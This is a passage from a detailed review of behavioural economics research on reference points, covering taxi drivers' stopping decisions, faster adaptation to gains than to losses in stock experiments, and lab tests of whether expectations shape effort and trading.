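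They estimate from these decisions that drivers absorb about 40% of an earnings surprise within an hour and about 90% within four. They also tried a more literal reading of Kőszegi and Rabin, in which the reference point equals what the driver had expected one trip, one hour or one day earlier. All three versions fitted the drivers' decisions less well. With a one-hour lag, for example, money earned in the past hour would have a strong effect and older earnings almost none, but the actual effect fades gradually.

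Tiredness, an expected slowdown in business and a shortage of cash do not seem to explain why drivers stop after a good hour. The pattern is similar early and late in the shift, when tiredness should differ. Business usually stays better than normal in the hour after a good one. The 261 drivers who appear to own their cabs responded about twice as strongly to their total earnings as drivers in general, which counts against a shortage of cash. In another test, Thakral and Tô used only the differences in earnings that came from faster traffic, which has little to do with a driver's effort. The effect of the most recent hour remained, but the estimates for earlier hours were too imprecise to confirm the gradual fade.

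Thakral and Tô estimate a single θ for good and bad surprises together. Neither the article nor *Online Appendix to Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (Thakral and Tô, 2021) tests whether drivers absorb gains faster than losses, so the results support slow adjustment but are not evidence for or against a difference in speed between the two.

### Farber's objection

The argument about taxi drivers predates this study. In 1997, Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler reported that New York drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour, as if they stopped once they reached a daily income target. This surprised economists because drivers could earn the same money in less time by working more on good days and less on bad ones.

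Farber (2014), in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, reached the opposite conclusion from trip records for 2009 to 2013. When hourly earnings rose by 10%, drivers worked about 6% longer. Drivers with a fixed earnings target would have worked about 10% less. Comparing hours directly with hourly earnings gave a slightly negative relationship, but this comparison is unreliable because researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing total earnings by hours. If a record overstates a driver's hours, it also understates his hourly earnings, which makes long days look badly paid. Farber avoided this error by using other drivers' earnings on the same day.

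The title refers to the popular idea that drivers find passengers easily in the rain, reach their income targets early and go home. Farber found about 7% fewer taxis on the street in rainy hours, but hourly earnings were no higher, because traffic was slower. So drivers weren't reaching their targets any sooner, and some probably stopped because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

Farber also estimated that drivers could have anticipated about seven-eighths of the variation in hourly earnings. If reference points follow expectations, only the remaining eighth can produce gains and losses, so reference points could explain only a small part of how long drivers work. Even on days when earnings were very close to normal, when a target should have the most effect, drivers worked longer when they earned more. Farber concluded that reference points do not play a large role.

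A moving reference point can explain much of this. A driver who has a good morning has raised his reference point by the afternoon, so he has little reason to go home early. Farber compared whole days, and most of the effect disappears over that span. In Thakral and Tô's results, 10% higher earnings over the whole shift raise the chance of stopping by only 3%.

Thakral and Tô also criticize the earlier methods. On weekend nights, hourly earnings rise late in the evening, so a driver who stays out longer for any reason will have higher average earnings. Using a method like Farber's, they found that a 10% rise in hourly earnings went with nearly 13% more hours on weekend nights, but only about 3% more on weekday nights. They also simulated drivers who ignored their earnings when deciding to stop. Several earlier statistical models, including some of Farber's, wrongly showed an effect of earnings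 in these simulations, and the error could go in either direction.

One worry is that this reply could excuse almost any negative result. The closer θ is to 0, the more a driver with a reference point behaves like a driver without one, so a researcher who finds no effect can always say that the reference point moved too fast. Thakral and Tô have a good answer, because their model reproduces the fading effect of earlier earnings even though they did not fit it to that pattern. But Farber is still right that the effect is small, so the taxi data are better evidence about how reference points move than about how much they matter. An extra $26 in the eighth hour raises the chance of stopping from 13.2% to about 14.6%, and ten more minutes of work has almost as large an effect.

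### Minutes, hours or months

The Hungarian job seekers took months to adjust, while the taxi drivers took hours. Thakral and Tô mention a study of people who moved to a new city, in which past experience affected how much they were willing to pay for housing, but the effect had disappeared among those who moved again within a year. The speed of adjustment may depend on how much is at stake and how often people face the situation, but nobody has varied either systematically.

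People may need only minutes to adapt to small sums in an experiment. In an online study reported in *Essays on Misperceptions of Probabilities and Values*, Kerekov (2022) gave 165 people either €1 or €3. Some knew what they would get, and for others a coin flip decided the amount. They then read texts for at least 10 or 15 minutes before saying how many tedious counting tasks they would do for further payments. If people in the coin-flip group had fully adjusted to the result, they should have been as willing to work as those who had received the same amount for certain.

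Kerekov found no significant difference between the two €3 groups after 10 minutes. After 15 minutes, those who had been sure of their €3 were willing to do about 11 more tasks than those who had won it on the coin flip. The €1 groups didn't differ significantly at either time. Kerekov concludes that for the larger reward, the reference point takes between 10 and 15 minutes to adjust.

The difference between the groups appeared only after the longer wait, but it should have shrunk with time if people were getting used to their €3. Kerekov's explanation is that people first needed 10 to 15 minutes to take in that they had faced a coin flip, and hadn't yet adjusted to its result. So the experiment doesn't show how long people take to get used to winning €3. Each group in these comparisons had only about 20 people, and the two groups who knew what they would get also differed from each other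 after 15 minutes, which the theory doesn't predict. Earlier experiments by Song in 2016 and Buffat and Senn in 2015 found that people adjusted to small sums within 10 minutes, and Kerekov's result is too weak to overturn those findings.

### The weight of the first price

Any average of past experiences has to give each one some weight. Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007), in *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, tried to measure the weights directly. They showed 55 students 63 charts of a share price and asked them to imagine that they had bought the share at the first price and then gone on holiday, where they could watch the price but not trade. For each chart, the students named the selling price that would make them neither happy nor unhappy. Many charts came in pairs that differed in only one respect, such as the first or highest price.

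The first price had a weight of about 47%, the latest about 24% and the average of all the prices about 30%. The highest and lowest prices made little difference. A rise and fall in the middle prices moved the students' answers by €6.11, slightly more than the €4.15 from a fall and recovery. The order of the middle prices had no consistent effect. The published version, *Reference-Point Formation and Updating* (Baucells, Weber and Welfens, 2011), also found that the first and last prices mattered most and that older middle prices didn't have less weight than more recent ones.

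These results contradict a simple moving average, in which the first price would count no more than any other. They are also a problem for the θ rule. Suppose there are five prices, and the reference point starts at the first and moves towards each new price in turn. The rule always gives the fourth price more weight than the second, but the students showed no such tendency. The rule can still give the first price a large weight if the reference point moves slowly enough. With θ = 0.6, the first price has a weight of 13% and the latest 40%, but with θ = 0.8, the first has 41% and the latest 20%, which is not far from how the students weighted them.

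The first price in these charts was also the price the students had supposedly paid, so they may have given it extra weight. A taxi driver has no purchase price to remember. The students also saw each whole chart within seconds, so they had no time to get used to one price before the next appeared. Their answers may reflect how people sum up a series of prices more than how they adapt to living with a change.

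## The view that people adjust faster to gains than to losses

In models with a trailing reference point, the point moves up and down at the same rate, so the employee would take as long to get used to a $400 raise as to a $400 cut. In 1998 Michal Strahilevitz and George Loewenstein conjectured that people adapt more slowly to losses than to gains. Arkes and colleagues tested this in a 2008 study, first with imaginary stock prices and then with trades for money. They concluded that people adapt more after a gain than after a loss of the same size.

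### The $30 stock

Students in a finance course at Ohio State University imagined that they had bought a stock for $30. For 138 of them, it rose to $36 a month later, and they named the price it would need to reach the next month to make them just as happy as that rise had. For 141 others, it fell to $24, and they named the price that would make them just as sad as that fall had.

Someone whose reference point was still $30 would answer $36, which is $6 better than $30. Someone whose reference point had moved to $36 would need another $6 and answer $42. The average answer was $40.24, so reference points had apparently risen by $4.24, or 71% of the gain. After the fall, the average answer was $21.49, an apparent drop of $2.51, or 42% of the loss. Another 47 students imagined owning one stock that rose and one that fell. Those asked about the rising stock adapted by $3.82, and those asked about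 the falling one adapted by $1.55.

In another version, students imagined selling the stock at the new price and later buying it back at the same price. These trades leave an investor where she was, yet adaptation increased to $5.84 after the gain and $3.07 after the loss. Arkes and colleagues think the sale helps people treat the first gain or loss as finished. But this version also added a month to the story, so the increase may have come from students imagining more time to get used to the change.

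### How a selling price can reveal a reference point

Students may answer carelessly when their answers have no consequences, and some may have named a high price because they expected the stock to keep rising. Arkes and colleagues therefore ran a trading experiment with 100 students. Coin flips decided the final prices, and the students earned between $15 and $25, depending on their trading results.

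Each student started with a stock that had cost $20. In some rounds it rose to $26, and a coin flip would then take it to $30 or $22. In others it fell to $14, and the flip would take it to $18 or $10. Before the flip, the student stated the lowest price she would accept for the stock. The experimenter then drew a random offer between the two possible final prices. If the offer was at least her minimum, she sold at the offered price. Otherwise, she kept the stock until the flip.

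Under these rules, a student does best by stating the true minimum price she would accept. If the stock is worth $25 to her and she asks for only $24, she may have to sell it for $24.50. If she asks for $26, she may miss an offer of $25.50. Even so, when Arkes and colleagues surveyed 46 of the students, more than a quarter said they had not stated their true minimum.

An honest minimum makes selling and holding equally attractive. For the stock that rose, with R as the reference point and v as the value function from prospect theory, this means:

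v(minimum price − R) = ½v(30 − R) + ½v(22 − R)

Arkes and colleagues put in each student's minimum price and solved for R. The distance between R and the original $20 is the amount of adaptation. The averages were:

| | After the $6 rise | After the $6 fall |
|---|---|---|
| Stock held throughout | $5.75 | $5.13 |
| Stock sold and bought back | $6.10 | $5.55 |
| Average of both | $5.93 | $5.34 |

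The difference between gains and losses is $0.59, about a tenth of the price change, compared with $1.73 in the first questionnaire. It is probably not due to chance (p = 0.01), but these students seem to have adapted almost completely in both directions.

Much of the reduction in the difference came with the change of method, so it may not be due to the money. Arkes and colleagues had already used the same kind of calculation in a questionnaire about coin flips with no money at stake, and got $6.38 after a gain and $5.49 after a loss. Selling and buying back increased adaptation by an average of $0.39 in the paid experiment, but there it also came with a break of 10 to 25 minutes. In the coin-flip questionnaire, selling and buying back made almost no difference.

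### Closing a mental account

Arkes and colleagues explain the asymmetry with mental accounts, an idea from the economist Richard Thaler. While an investor's mental account for a stock is open, she compares the stock's price with what she paid. When she closes the account, she treats her gain or loss up to that point as finished and starts again from a new reference point.

Under this explanation, people close mental accounts when doing so feels good. Because of diminishing sensitivity, two separate gains of $50 feel better than one gain of $100, and two $50 parking tickets hurt more than one $100 ticket. Closing an account at a profit is also pleasant, while closing one at a loss is painful. Both effects give people reason to move their reference point after a gain and leave it alone after a loss.

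Arkes and colleagues worked out which reference point would make an investor happiest in their own experiment. They added the value of what she counts as finished to the value of what may happen next. For the stock that rose to $26, the total is:

v(R − 20) + ½v(30 − R) + ½v(22 − R)

For the stock that fell, 18 and 10 replace 30 and 22. With an exponent of 0.88 and λ = 2.25, the totals are:

| Movement of the reference point towards the new price | Total value after the rise | Total value after the fall |
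|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | −10.6 |
| $2 | 5.0 | −11.2 |
| $6 | 2.7 | −13.0 |

After the rise, they find that the best whole-dollar reference point is $22, though about $21.50 is very slightly better. The investor enjoys $2 of the gain now and keeps the other $4 as a cushion, so even the worse result of the coin flip isn't a loss. After the fall, the best choice is to stay at $20, because lowering the reference point would make her feel part of the loss straight away and make a further loss hurt more.

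The explanation correctly predicts more adaptation to gains than to losses, but it gets the amounts wrong. It predicts that students will adapt by $2 after the gain and not at all after the loss, but they adapted by an average of $5.93 and $5.34, respectively. The predicted difference is more than three times the measured one. Arkes and colleagues sensibly concede that a "tug of reality" pulls people towards the current price whatever they would like to believe. But they don't measure the strength of this effect, so the theory can fit almost any amount of adaptation as long as people adapt more to gains. And if reality accounts for more than $5 of the movement in each direction, the wish to feel good accounts for fairly little of it.

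Arkes and colleagues also use their account to explain why people take more risks after a win, which Thaler and Eric Johnson found in 1990. A winner who has only partly adapted still feels ahead, so a later loss hurts less. This explanation works best if people adapt slowly to gains, but in the paid experiment, students who held the stock throughout had only 25 cents of their $6 gain left to cushion a loss. The account better explains why people keep putting money into a failing project, since someone who hasn't adapted to a loss has good reason to gamble on winning it back.

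A different explanation is that people pay more attention to gains. LeCompte's *Reference Price Adjustments for Winners and Losers* summarises four laboratory experiments from *Why Do Investors Update Reference Prices Asymmetrically?* by Susan Grant, Ying Xie and Dilip Soman. Each experiment had between 60 and 95 students. After a gain, the students looked for a good moment to take a profit, so they followed the price and updated their reference point. After a loss, they aimed to break even, so their reference point stayed closer to the price they had paid. They also remembered the price history of rising stocks more accurately.

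Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi similarly found that investors are more likely to check their portfolios when the market is up. Arkes and colleagues reply that differences in attention between rising and falling markets can't be the only cause, because their own results suggest that people adapt more to gains whichever way the overall market is moving. But people may still pay more attention to a stock they own if it has risen than if it has fallen. The attention explanation also predicts that people will adapt faster to losses they can't ignore, such as a pay cut that shows up every month, than to losses on a stock they can avoid looking at.

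### The same questions in China and Korea

In *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation* (2010), Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues repeated both of their 2008 methods with students in China, South Korea and the United States. The questionnaire went to 251 students and the trading experiment had 386, though many of the trading answers were unusable. Chinese and Korean students gave similar answers, so the averages combine the two groups. The trading figures are for stocks that students held throughout.

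| | After the $6 gain | After the $6 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, China and Korea | $6.15 | $4.21 |
| Questionnaire, United States | $3.63 | $2.56 |
| Trading, China and Korea | $6.65 | $5.54 |
| Trading, United States | $6.62 | $4.92 |

People adapted more to gains than to losses in every row, so the result is unlikely to be limited to American students. The size of the difference was less consistent. In the questionnaire, it was larger in China and Korea than in the United States ($1.94 against $1.07), but in the trading experiment it was smaller ($1.11 against $1.70).

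Students in China and Korea adapted more overall than the American students. Arkes and colleagues attribute this to lower loss aversion (an estimated λ of 1.55, compared with 1.89 for the Americans). Someone who minds losses less has less to fear from closing an account at a loss or from raising a reference point that the price may later fall below.

Selling and buying back slightly increased adaptation among the Americans but reduced it among the Chinese and Korean students, for example from $5.54 to $5.10 after a loss. Arkes and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which Chinese students were more likely than Americans to expect a trend to reverse. They argue that if the sale draws attention to the first price change, people who expect a reversal will adapt to it less. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Based on the mental-accounting explanation, they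 had expected a forced sale to close the account and increase adaptation in all three countries, but it did so only among the Americans.

Three of the averages are also above $6. Taken literally, they mean that after a stock rose from $20 to $26, for example, the typical reference point was about $26.60. A reference point that moves towards the current price shouldn't pass it. Some students may have expected a further rise, although in the trading experiment the coin made a rise and a fall equally likely. The method of calculation may also have inflated the averages.

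### Dollars or percentages

The questionnaires are based on the assumption that people judge a gain by its size in dollars, but many investors think in percentages, which changes the results a good deal. A rise from $30 to $36 is a gain of 20%. A student who has fully adapted to $36 needs another 20% gain to be as happy again, a rise of $7.20 to $43.20. If the price instead falls 20% to $24, another 20% fall is only $4.80. Measured in dollars, her adaptation to the gain seems much larger than her adaptation to the loss, even though she adapted completely to both.

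For someone who thinks in percentages, the new reference point is the average answer divided by 1.2 after the gain and by 0.8 after the loss.

| Questionnaire | Gain, in dollars | Loss, in dollars | Gain, if students used percentages | Loss, if students used percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US study | $4.24 | $2.51 | $3.53 | $3.14 |
| First US study, with sale | $5.84 | $3.07 | $4.87 | $3.84 |
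| First US study, two stocks | $3.82 | $1.55 | $3.18 | $1.94 |
| China and Korea | $6.15 | $4.21 | $5.13 | $5.26 |
| Later US study | $3.63 | $2.56 | $3.03 | $3.20 |

The difference in the main questionnaire falls from $1.73 to about $0.40, and in the later study it disappears. More than a dollar remains in the versions with a sale or two stocks, but those had far fewer students. The questionnaires are therefore weak evidence for the asymmetry, though this doesn't refute it, because nobody knows how many students thought in percentages.

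The trading experiments don't have this problem, because the formula gives the same reference point whether people count in dollars or percentages, but their results depend on the assumed shape of the value function.

### The exponent

To solve for a student's reference point, Arkes and colleagues needed an exponent for the value function. Tversky and Kahneman had estimated 0.88, but with an exponent that high, some of the students' minimum prices matched no reference point. So Arkes and colleagues used 0.2, which bends the curve much more sharply and left only five unusable answers. In the later study, they measured exponents of 0.97 for students in China and Korea and 0.84 for Americans. With these, they could find a reference point for only 20% to 30% of the answers, so they used 0.5 instead.

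The choice matters a lot. The next table gives the minimum price the formula implies for the stock that rose to $26, with λ = 2.25.

| Reference point | Minimum price with exponent 0.2 | Minimum price with exponent 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $24.77 | $25.82 |
| $22 | $22.25 | $25.64 |
| $24 | $24.00 | $24.30 |
| $26 | $25.99 | $25.07 |

With an exponent of 0.2, the minimum price almost equals the reference point once the reference point is a little above $22. A student who asks for $25.75 therefore appears to have a reference point of about that amount and to have adapted to nearly all of the gain. With an exponent of 0.88, the same answer fits a reference point of either $21.30 or $27.90. An exponent of 0.2 can also give two solutions. A minimum price of $24.77 fits both someone who hasn't adapted at all and someone whose reference point is $24.77. Arkes and colleagues don't explain how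 they chose between such solutions.

Because the formula with 0.2 returns a value so close to the selling price, the selling prices can be estimated from the averages. Students who held their stock seem to have asked for about $25.75 after the rise and $14.86 after the fall. The coin flips made these stocks worth $26 and $14 on average, so the students asked for slightly less than the winner's average value and clearly more than the loser's. Prospect theory predicts this pattern even if nobody has adapted, because people whose reference point is still $20 avoid risk after the gain and seek it after the loss. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, they would ask for $25.24 and $14.76.

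The 0.2 also conflicts with the 0.88 used to explain the results. If Arkes and colleagues had used 0.2 in both places, an investor trying to feel as good as possible after the fall to $14 would raise her reference point to about $22.50, more than she had paid for the stock.

In the later study, Arkes and colleagues tried many combinations of λ and the exponent, with exponents from 0.2 to 0.9. They found more adaptation to gains than to losses in every combination, and 1,000 simulations in which λ and the exponent varied from person to person gave the same result. However, the share of answers they could use fell from over 90% at the lowest exponents to under 10% at the highest. The direction of the result holds within their method, but the amount of adaptation remains very uncertain.

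A simpler method is to ask people for their reference point. In an online study, *All's Well That Ends Well?*, Grosshans and Zeisberger (2017) showed 144 people charts of stocks they had supposedly owned for a year and asked what selling price would leave them neither happy nor unhappy. People's answers were close to the current price if the stock had risen since purchase, but stayed near the purchase price if it had fallen. This supports the asymmetry without assuming anything about exponents, and is probably the best evidence for it here.

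This isn't conclusive, though. Grosshans and Zeisberger also describe the answer as a minimum selling price, and someone determined not to sell at a loss may name what she paid even if she has got used to the lower value. People also spent only about 45 seconds on each stock, which is very little time to get used to a gain or a loss.

### More adaptation or faster adaptation

None of these experiments followed people over several dates, so none measured how fast people adjust. In the questionnaires, students imagined how they would feel after a month or two. In the trading experiments, they stated a price once after each change, within minutes or at most about half an hour.

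The results of the first questionnaire could mean either that people adapt more slowly to losses than to gains, or that they never fully adapt to losses. Suppose that a month after the change, people have adapted to 71% of a gain and 42% of a loss. If they absorb 42% of the remaining loss every month, they will reach 71% in a little over two months and nearly 100% within a year. But if they stop at 42%, they will go on feeling more than half of the loss for good. The θ rule can describe the first case with a higher θ for losses, but the second case needs a different rule, because any θ below 1 eventually brings the reference point all the way to the new level.

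### Past peaks as reference points

If people fully adapted to every price rise and never to a fall, their reference point would always be the highest price they had seen. In an experiment in Gneezy's *Updating the Reference Level* (2005), people decided when to sell a stock whose price moved at random. The historical peak described their decisions better than other possible reference points. The experiment didn't measure how much people adapted to each rise or fall, but Arkes and colleagues see this result as a natural consequence of adapting faster to gains than to losses.

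Their own figures don't support this very well. Suppose a stock goes from $30 to $36 and back to $30, and an investor's reference point moves 71% of the way to the new price after a rise and 42% after a fall. Her reference point rises to about $34.25, then falls to about $32.50. If the price keeps swinging between $30 and $36, her reference point will be near $33 after each fall and near $35 after each rise, never settling at the peak. With the paid experiment's figures of 96% and 86%, a stock that goes from $20 to $26 and back leaves her with a reference point of about $20.80. For the peak to remain the reference point, people would have to adapt to losses far less than these students did.

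The mental-accounting explanation doesn't predict that people use peaks as reference points either. An investor who wants to feel good should raise her reference point only to $22 when her stock reaches $26, so that she keeps a cushion. If she used the peak, she would see a loss almost all the time.

However, real sales provide good evidence that peaks matter. Quispe-Torreblanca, Hume and colleagues (2023), in *At the Top of the Mind*, used British records of home sales from 1995 to 2019 and about 8,800 accounts at a stockbroker. A stock worth more than its owner had paid, but less than its peak, was about 50% more likely to be sold than one at a loss. A stock above both its purchase price and its earlier peak was 130% more likely to be sold. For homes, the figures were 40% and 96%.

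Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues suggest that owners pay attention to the highest of several possible reference points, such as the purchase price and the peak. This doesn't require anyone to adapt faster to gains. Owners may also expect the price to return to its peak, which would fit the finding that investors were more likely to buy more of a stock the further it had fallen from its peak. Both explanations fit the finding that only peaks reached while the investor owned the stock matter.

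Experiments with price charts have produced different results on how much an earlier high matters as a reference point. It had little effect on the students Baucells and colleagues tested, but Leeds University Business School's *How reference points shape our perception of gain and loss* describes research in which it was the most important reference point after the purchase price. An investor who bought a share at £5, saw it reach £8 and then watched it fall back to £5 might feel a loss because she could have sold at £8.

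Satisfaction ratings in Grosshans and Zeisberger's experiment also suggest that both peaks and low points matter. On a scale from −4 to +4, people gave an average of 1.40 to a stock that rose fairly steadily to a 10% gain. They gave 0.25 to a stock that was up 30% before dropping back to the same gain, and 2.06 to one that fell 30% before recovering to a 10% gain. If their reference point had never come down, the recovery would have been no more pleasing than the steady rise. These people seem to have adapted to the fall at least partly, although the ratings may also reflect a liking for stories that end well.

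### Selling winners and keeping losers

Investors tend to sell stocks that have risen and keep those that have fallen, a pattern economists call the disposition effect. A reference point fixed at the purchase price can produce this pattern, so adapting faster to gains than to losses is not the only possible explanation.

De Giorgi, Kachel and Leitner (2026), in *Reference Points Driven Investors' Demand, Disposition Effect and Momentum in Stock Returns*, model a stock market in which investors have prospect theory preferences and a reference point that changes over time, partly at random. They prove that the disposition effect can occur in this model only if investors adapt differently to gains and losses. Investors in the model also anticipate how their reference points will move, and these expectations affect how much extra return they demand for holding stocks.

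De Giorgi and colleagues then found that the same conditions help explain two patterns in stock returns. One is momentum, the tendency of stocks that have done well to keep doing well for a while. The other is the tendency of very recent price changes to reverse.

This makes the asymmetry more useful to economists because it connects how individual investors behave to what happens in the market. It is still indirect evidence about how people adapt. The proof holds for a particular kind of moving reference point, and the test uses market returns rather than measuring anyone's reference point. Mark Grinblatt and Bing Han had already linked prospect theory to momentum in 2005, using a reference point that adjusts equally readily to gains and losses.

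Selling decisions also depend on what investors expect. *Why Do Investors Sell Losers?* (Lee, Kräussl and colleagues, 2010) argues that investors are most likely to sell a falling investment if they expect it to do badly and have adapted little to their earlier losses. The investor in the example whose stock fell from $30 to $20 held on because she had adapted little, but she thought a rise and a fall were equally likely. An investor who has adapted little may therefore hold or sell, so a researcher can't tell from the sale alone how far she has adapted.

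## Do expectations alone change behaviour?

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to estimate what investors, taxi drivers and job seekers expect. In an experiment, they can tell people the exact chance of each result and then change only that chance. If Kőszegi and Rabin are right, people with different chances should behave differently even when they own the same things and face the same choice, whereas they should behave alike if they compare outcomes with the status quo. Most of these experiments involve either working for pay or trading small items, and the results conflict.

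### Working for pay that may not arrive

Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, asked students in Bonn to count the zeros in tables of 150 zeros and ones, a task chosen for being boring and useless. Each correct answer added 20 cents to a student's earnings, and she could stop whenever she liked within an hour. Before starting, she picked one of two sealed envelopes, which she opened only after she stopped. With one envelope she would receive her earnings, and with the other she would receive a fixed sum instead. The fixed sum was €3 for 60 students and €7 for another 60.

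The fixed sum doesn't depend on how much a student works, so a student who doesn't compare her pay with what she expected should ignore it. She has an even chance of receiving her earnings, so each table brings her 10 cents on average. A loss-averse student does make that comparison. If she has earned €2 and the fixed sum is €7, getting only her earnings would feel like a loss, and each further table makes that possible loss smaller. Once she has earned more than €7, getting the fixed sum would be the disappointment, and each further table makes it bigger. With η = 1 and λ = 2, a table is worth 15 cents to her while her earnings are below the fixed sum and 5 cents once they are above it. She should therefore tend to work longer when the fixed sum is higher, and she has good reason to stop exactly when her earnings match it.

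The students behaved much like this:

| | Fixed sum of €3 | Fixed sum of €7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings on stopping | €7.37 | €9.22 |
| Average time worked | 31.7 minutes | 38.1 minutes |
| Stopped at exactly €3 | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| Stopped at exactly €7 | 3.3% | 16.7% |

Abeler and colleagues tested whether students stopped at €3 or €7 just because they kept seeing the number. They gave a third group of 60 students cards reading "Acquired earnings" and "Acquired earnings plus 3 euros". These students saw "3 euros" as often as the first group did, but the most they could miss out on was €3, however long they worked. Only 3.3% of them stopped at €3.

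However, each student knew only her own fixed sum. Heffetz (2018) repeats in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?* an objection by Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster that a student offered €7 may have taken it as a hint about how much work was normal. The third group doesn't rule this out, because a €3 bonus on top of earnings gives no hint about how much to earn. Heffetz also points out that part of the difference came from students who stopped below €3 or above €7, where the model predicts no difference. When Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 318 people, the effect was 36% of the original size and could easily have been chance (p = 0.16).

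Uri Gneezy, Lorenz Goette, Charles Sprenger and Florian Zimmermann addressed the problem of hints in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence* (2017). In three of their groups, everyone knew that the alternative to their earnings could be $0 or $14, and only the chances differed. A loss-averse person should work more when the chance of $14 is higher.

| Chance of getting $14 | People | Average earnings on stopping |
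|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 30 | $7.35 |
| 2 in 8 | 29 | $4.86 |
| 3 in 8 | 29 | $8.34 |

Effort fell by a third from the first group to the middle one, then rose by more than two-thirds in the last. Heffetz knows of no model that explains this pattern. The changes in effort count against the standard view that only the pay per table matters, and the initial fall also counts against the view that higher expectations steadily raise effort. The groups were small, and individual earnings varied by about $4 to $5 around each group's average, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. But the rise from the middle group to the last is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006).

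### Keeping a mug or trading it

In the other kind of experiment, people receive an item that they may later be able to exchange. Ericson and Fuster gave 45 people a mug each and flipped a coin in front of them to decide whether each would have a 10% or a 90% chance of being allowed to trade it for a pen. Everyone owned a mug, but those with a 10% chance of trading expected to take theirs home, so giving it up should have felt more like a loss. In this group, 77% chose to keep the mug, compared with 43% of those with a 90% chance.

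The coin flip was important because it showed people that their chances were random. In an earlier version with 63 people, Ericson and Fuster didn't explain this, and the result reversed. Only 38% of those with a 10% chance of trading wanted to keep the mug, against 71% of those with a 90% chance. Someone who learns that she probably won't be allowed to trade her mug may suspect that the pen is better. A misleading hint of this kind works against the model here, but would work in its favour in the table-counting experiment.

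Ericson and Fuster also asked 112 people to name a selling price and again found that expectations mattered. Camerer and colleagues repeated that experiment with 262 people and found an effect 69% as large, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). It still replicated better than the table-counting experiment.

Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, tried to separate expectations from ownership altogether. Each of 102 students flipped a coin that matched her with a mug or a pen, which she didn't yet own. Some students had a 99% chance of receiving the matched item whatever they chose, while the rest had a 99% chance of receiving the item they chose. On a comprehension quiz about this, 92% answered both questions correctly at the first attempt.

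If expectations matter, the coin should have influenced students more when it almost certainly determined what they would take home. In that group, students assigned the mug were 8 percentage points more likely to choose a mug than those assigned the pen. In the group that would almost certainly get to choose, the difference was 17 points. The two figures were not clearly different, and a second experiment with 434 students also found no sign that expectations mattered.

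Expectations may affect behaviour only once people own something. To test this, Heffetz and List included conditions much closer to Ericson and Fuster's in the published version of 2014, which has three experiments and 560 people. People owned the item the coin had given them, and had a 10% or 90% chance of being able to exchange it. The coin again had less influence on those who expected to keep their item than on those who expected to be able to exchange it, at 11 points compared with 31 in one experiment and 8 compared with 16 in another. Heffetz calculates that each experiment rules out an effect as large as the 34 points Ericson and Fuster found.

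This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the model doesn't necessarily predict such a large effect. Suppose a mug owner has η = 1 and λ = 3, and chooses the best plan she knows she would follow through on. With a 10% chance of trading, she keeps the mug if it is worth at least half as much to her as the pen. With a 90% chance, she keeps it if it is worth at least two-thirds as much. Only people who value the mug at between half and two-thirds of the pen's value should behave differently in the two groups, and a third of participants are unlikely to fall in such a narrow range. The effect could be larger if people don't choose the best plan, but then the model barely restricts its size. The results that count against the model are those in which the effect went the wrong way, and most of these were too small to distinguish from chance.

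### Odds that have already been settled

In *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, Smith (2018) tested whether an expectation still affects people shortly after they know it was wrong. Sixty-five students at the University of Arizona drew a marble to try to win a water bottle. Some had a 10% chance and others had a 70% chance, and they counted the marbles themselves so that the odds would be clear. After handing out the prizes, Smith surprised them with an offer to buy or sell a bottle and asked for their prices.

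Because of the attachment effect, a student who lost after having a 70% chance of winning a bottle should pay more for one than a student who lost after having a 10% chance, about 1.55 times as much if η = 1 and λ = 3. But the 14 losers with a 70% chance offered $4.22 on average, and the 15 with a 10% chance offered $4.12. Owning a bottle made a much bigger difference, since winners who had a 70% chance wanted $7.30 to give theirs up.

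Smith argues that the experiment was sensitive enough because it detected the effect of ownership. But the important comparison involves only 29 people, and their offers varied widely. A rough calculation from the averages and their spread puts the true difference between about −$2.70 and +$2.90. The model predicts a difference of about $2.25, which the experiment can't rule out. Students may also have adjusted as soon as they drew the marble, in which case their earlier expectations no longer mattered by the time they named a price. Smith accepts this possibility, as well as the opposite one, that a few minutes were too short for the odds to become a reference point.

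*Randomizing Endowments*, by Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger, is another exchange experiment often listed among the failures. Researchers describe its early versions differently. Smith lists them as evidence against reference points based on uncertain expectations, while Heffetz describes tentative support that is "sensitive to small changes in experimental design". Small changes in design also reversed Ericson and Fuster's result, so this sensitivity may be the more useful finding.

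### Knowing the odds and getting used to them

Heffetz suggests that the experiments conflict because people may need to get used to the odds, not just understand them, before they treat them as a reference point. In his phrase, the beliefs have to "sink in". Someone who has looked forward to a holiday for months has had time for this, but someone in a laboratory who has just read that she has a 90% chance of keeping a pen may know the odds without yet feeling that not getting the pen would be a loss. Ericson and Fuster read their instructions aloud and showed pictures on a screen, while Heffetz and List used only printed text, which might explain why they got different results.

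To test this, Heffetz ran two exchange experiments in Jerusalem with 480 people. A coin flip decided whether each person got a water bottle or a chocolate bar. Each person then had either a 1 in 6 or a 5 in 6 chance of being allowed to exchange it, which a die roll would settle later. Before choosing, participants rolled a die 18 times for practice and coloured in a box after each roll. Most used one colour for a four and another for any other number, which matched the real odds. The others used one colour for even numbers and another for odd, so they had the same amount of practice but with irrelevant odds.

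The table combines these experiments with similar ones by Heffetz and List, for a total of 822 people. It shows how much more often people chose an item when the coin flip had given them that item than when it had given them the other one.

| | Probably able to exchange | Probably unable to exchange |
|---|---|---|
| No practice, or practice with irrelevant odds | 21 points | 7 points |
| Practice with the real odds | 2 points | 20 points |

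According to the model, the coin should influence people who expect to keep their item at least as much. This held only for people who had practised with the real odds, and the difference between the rows is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02).

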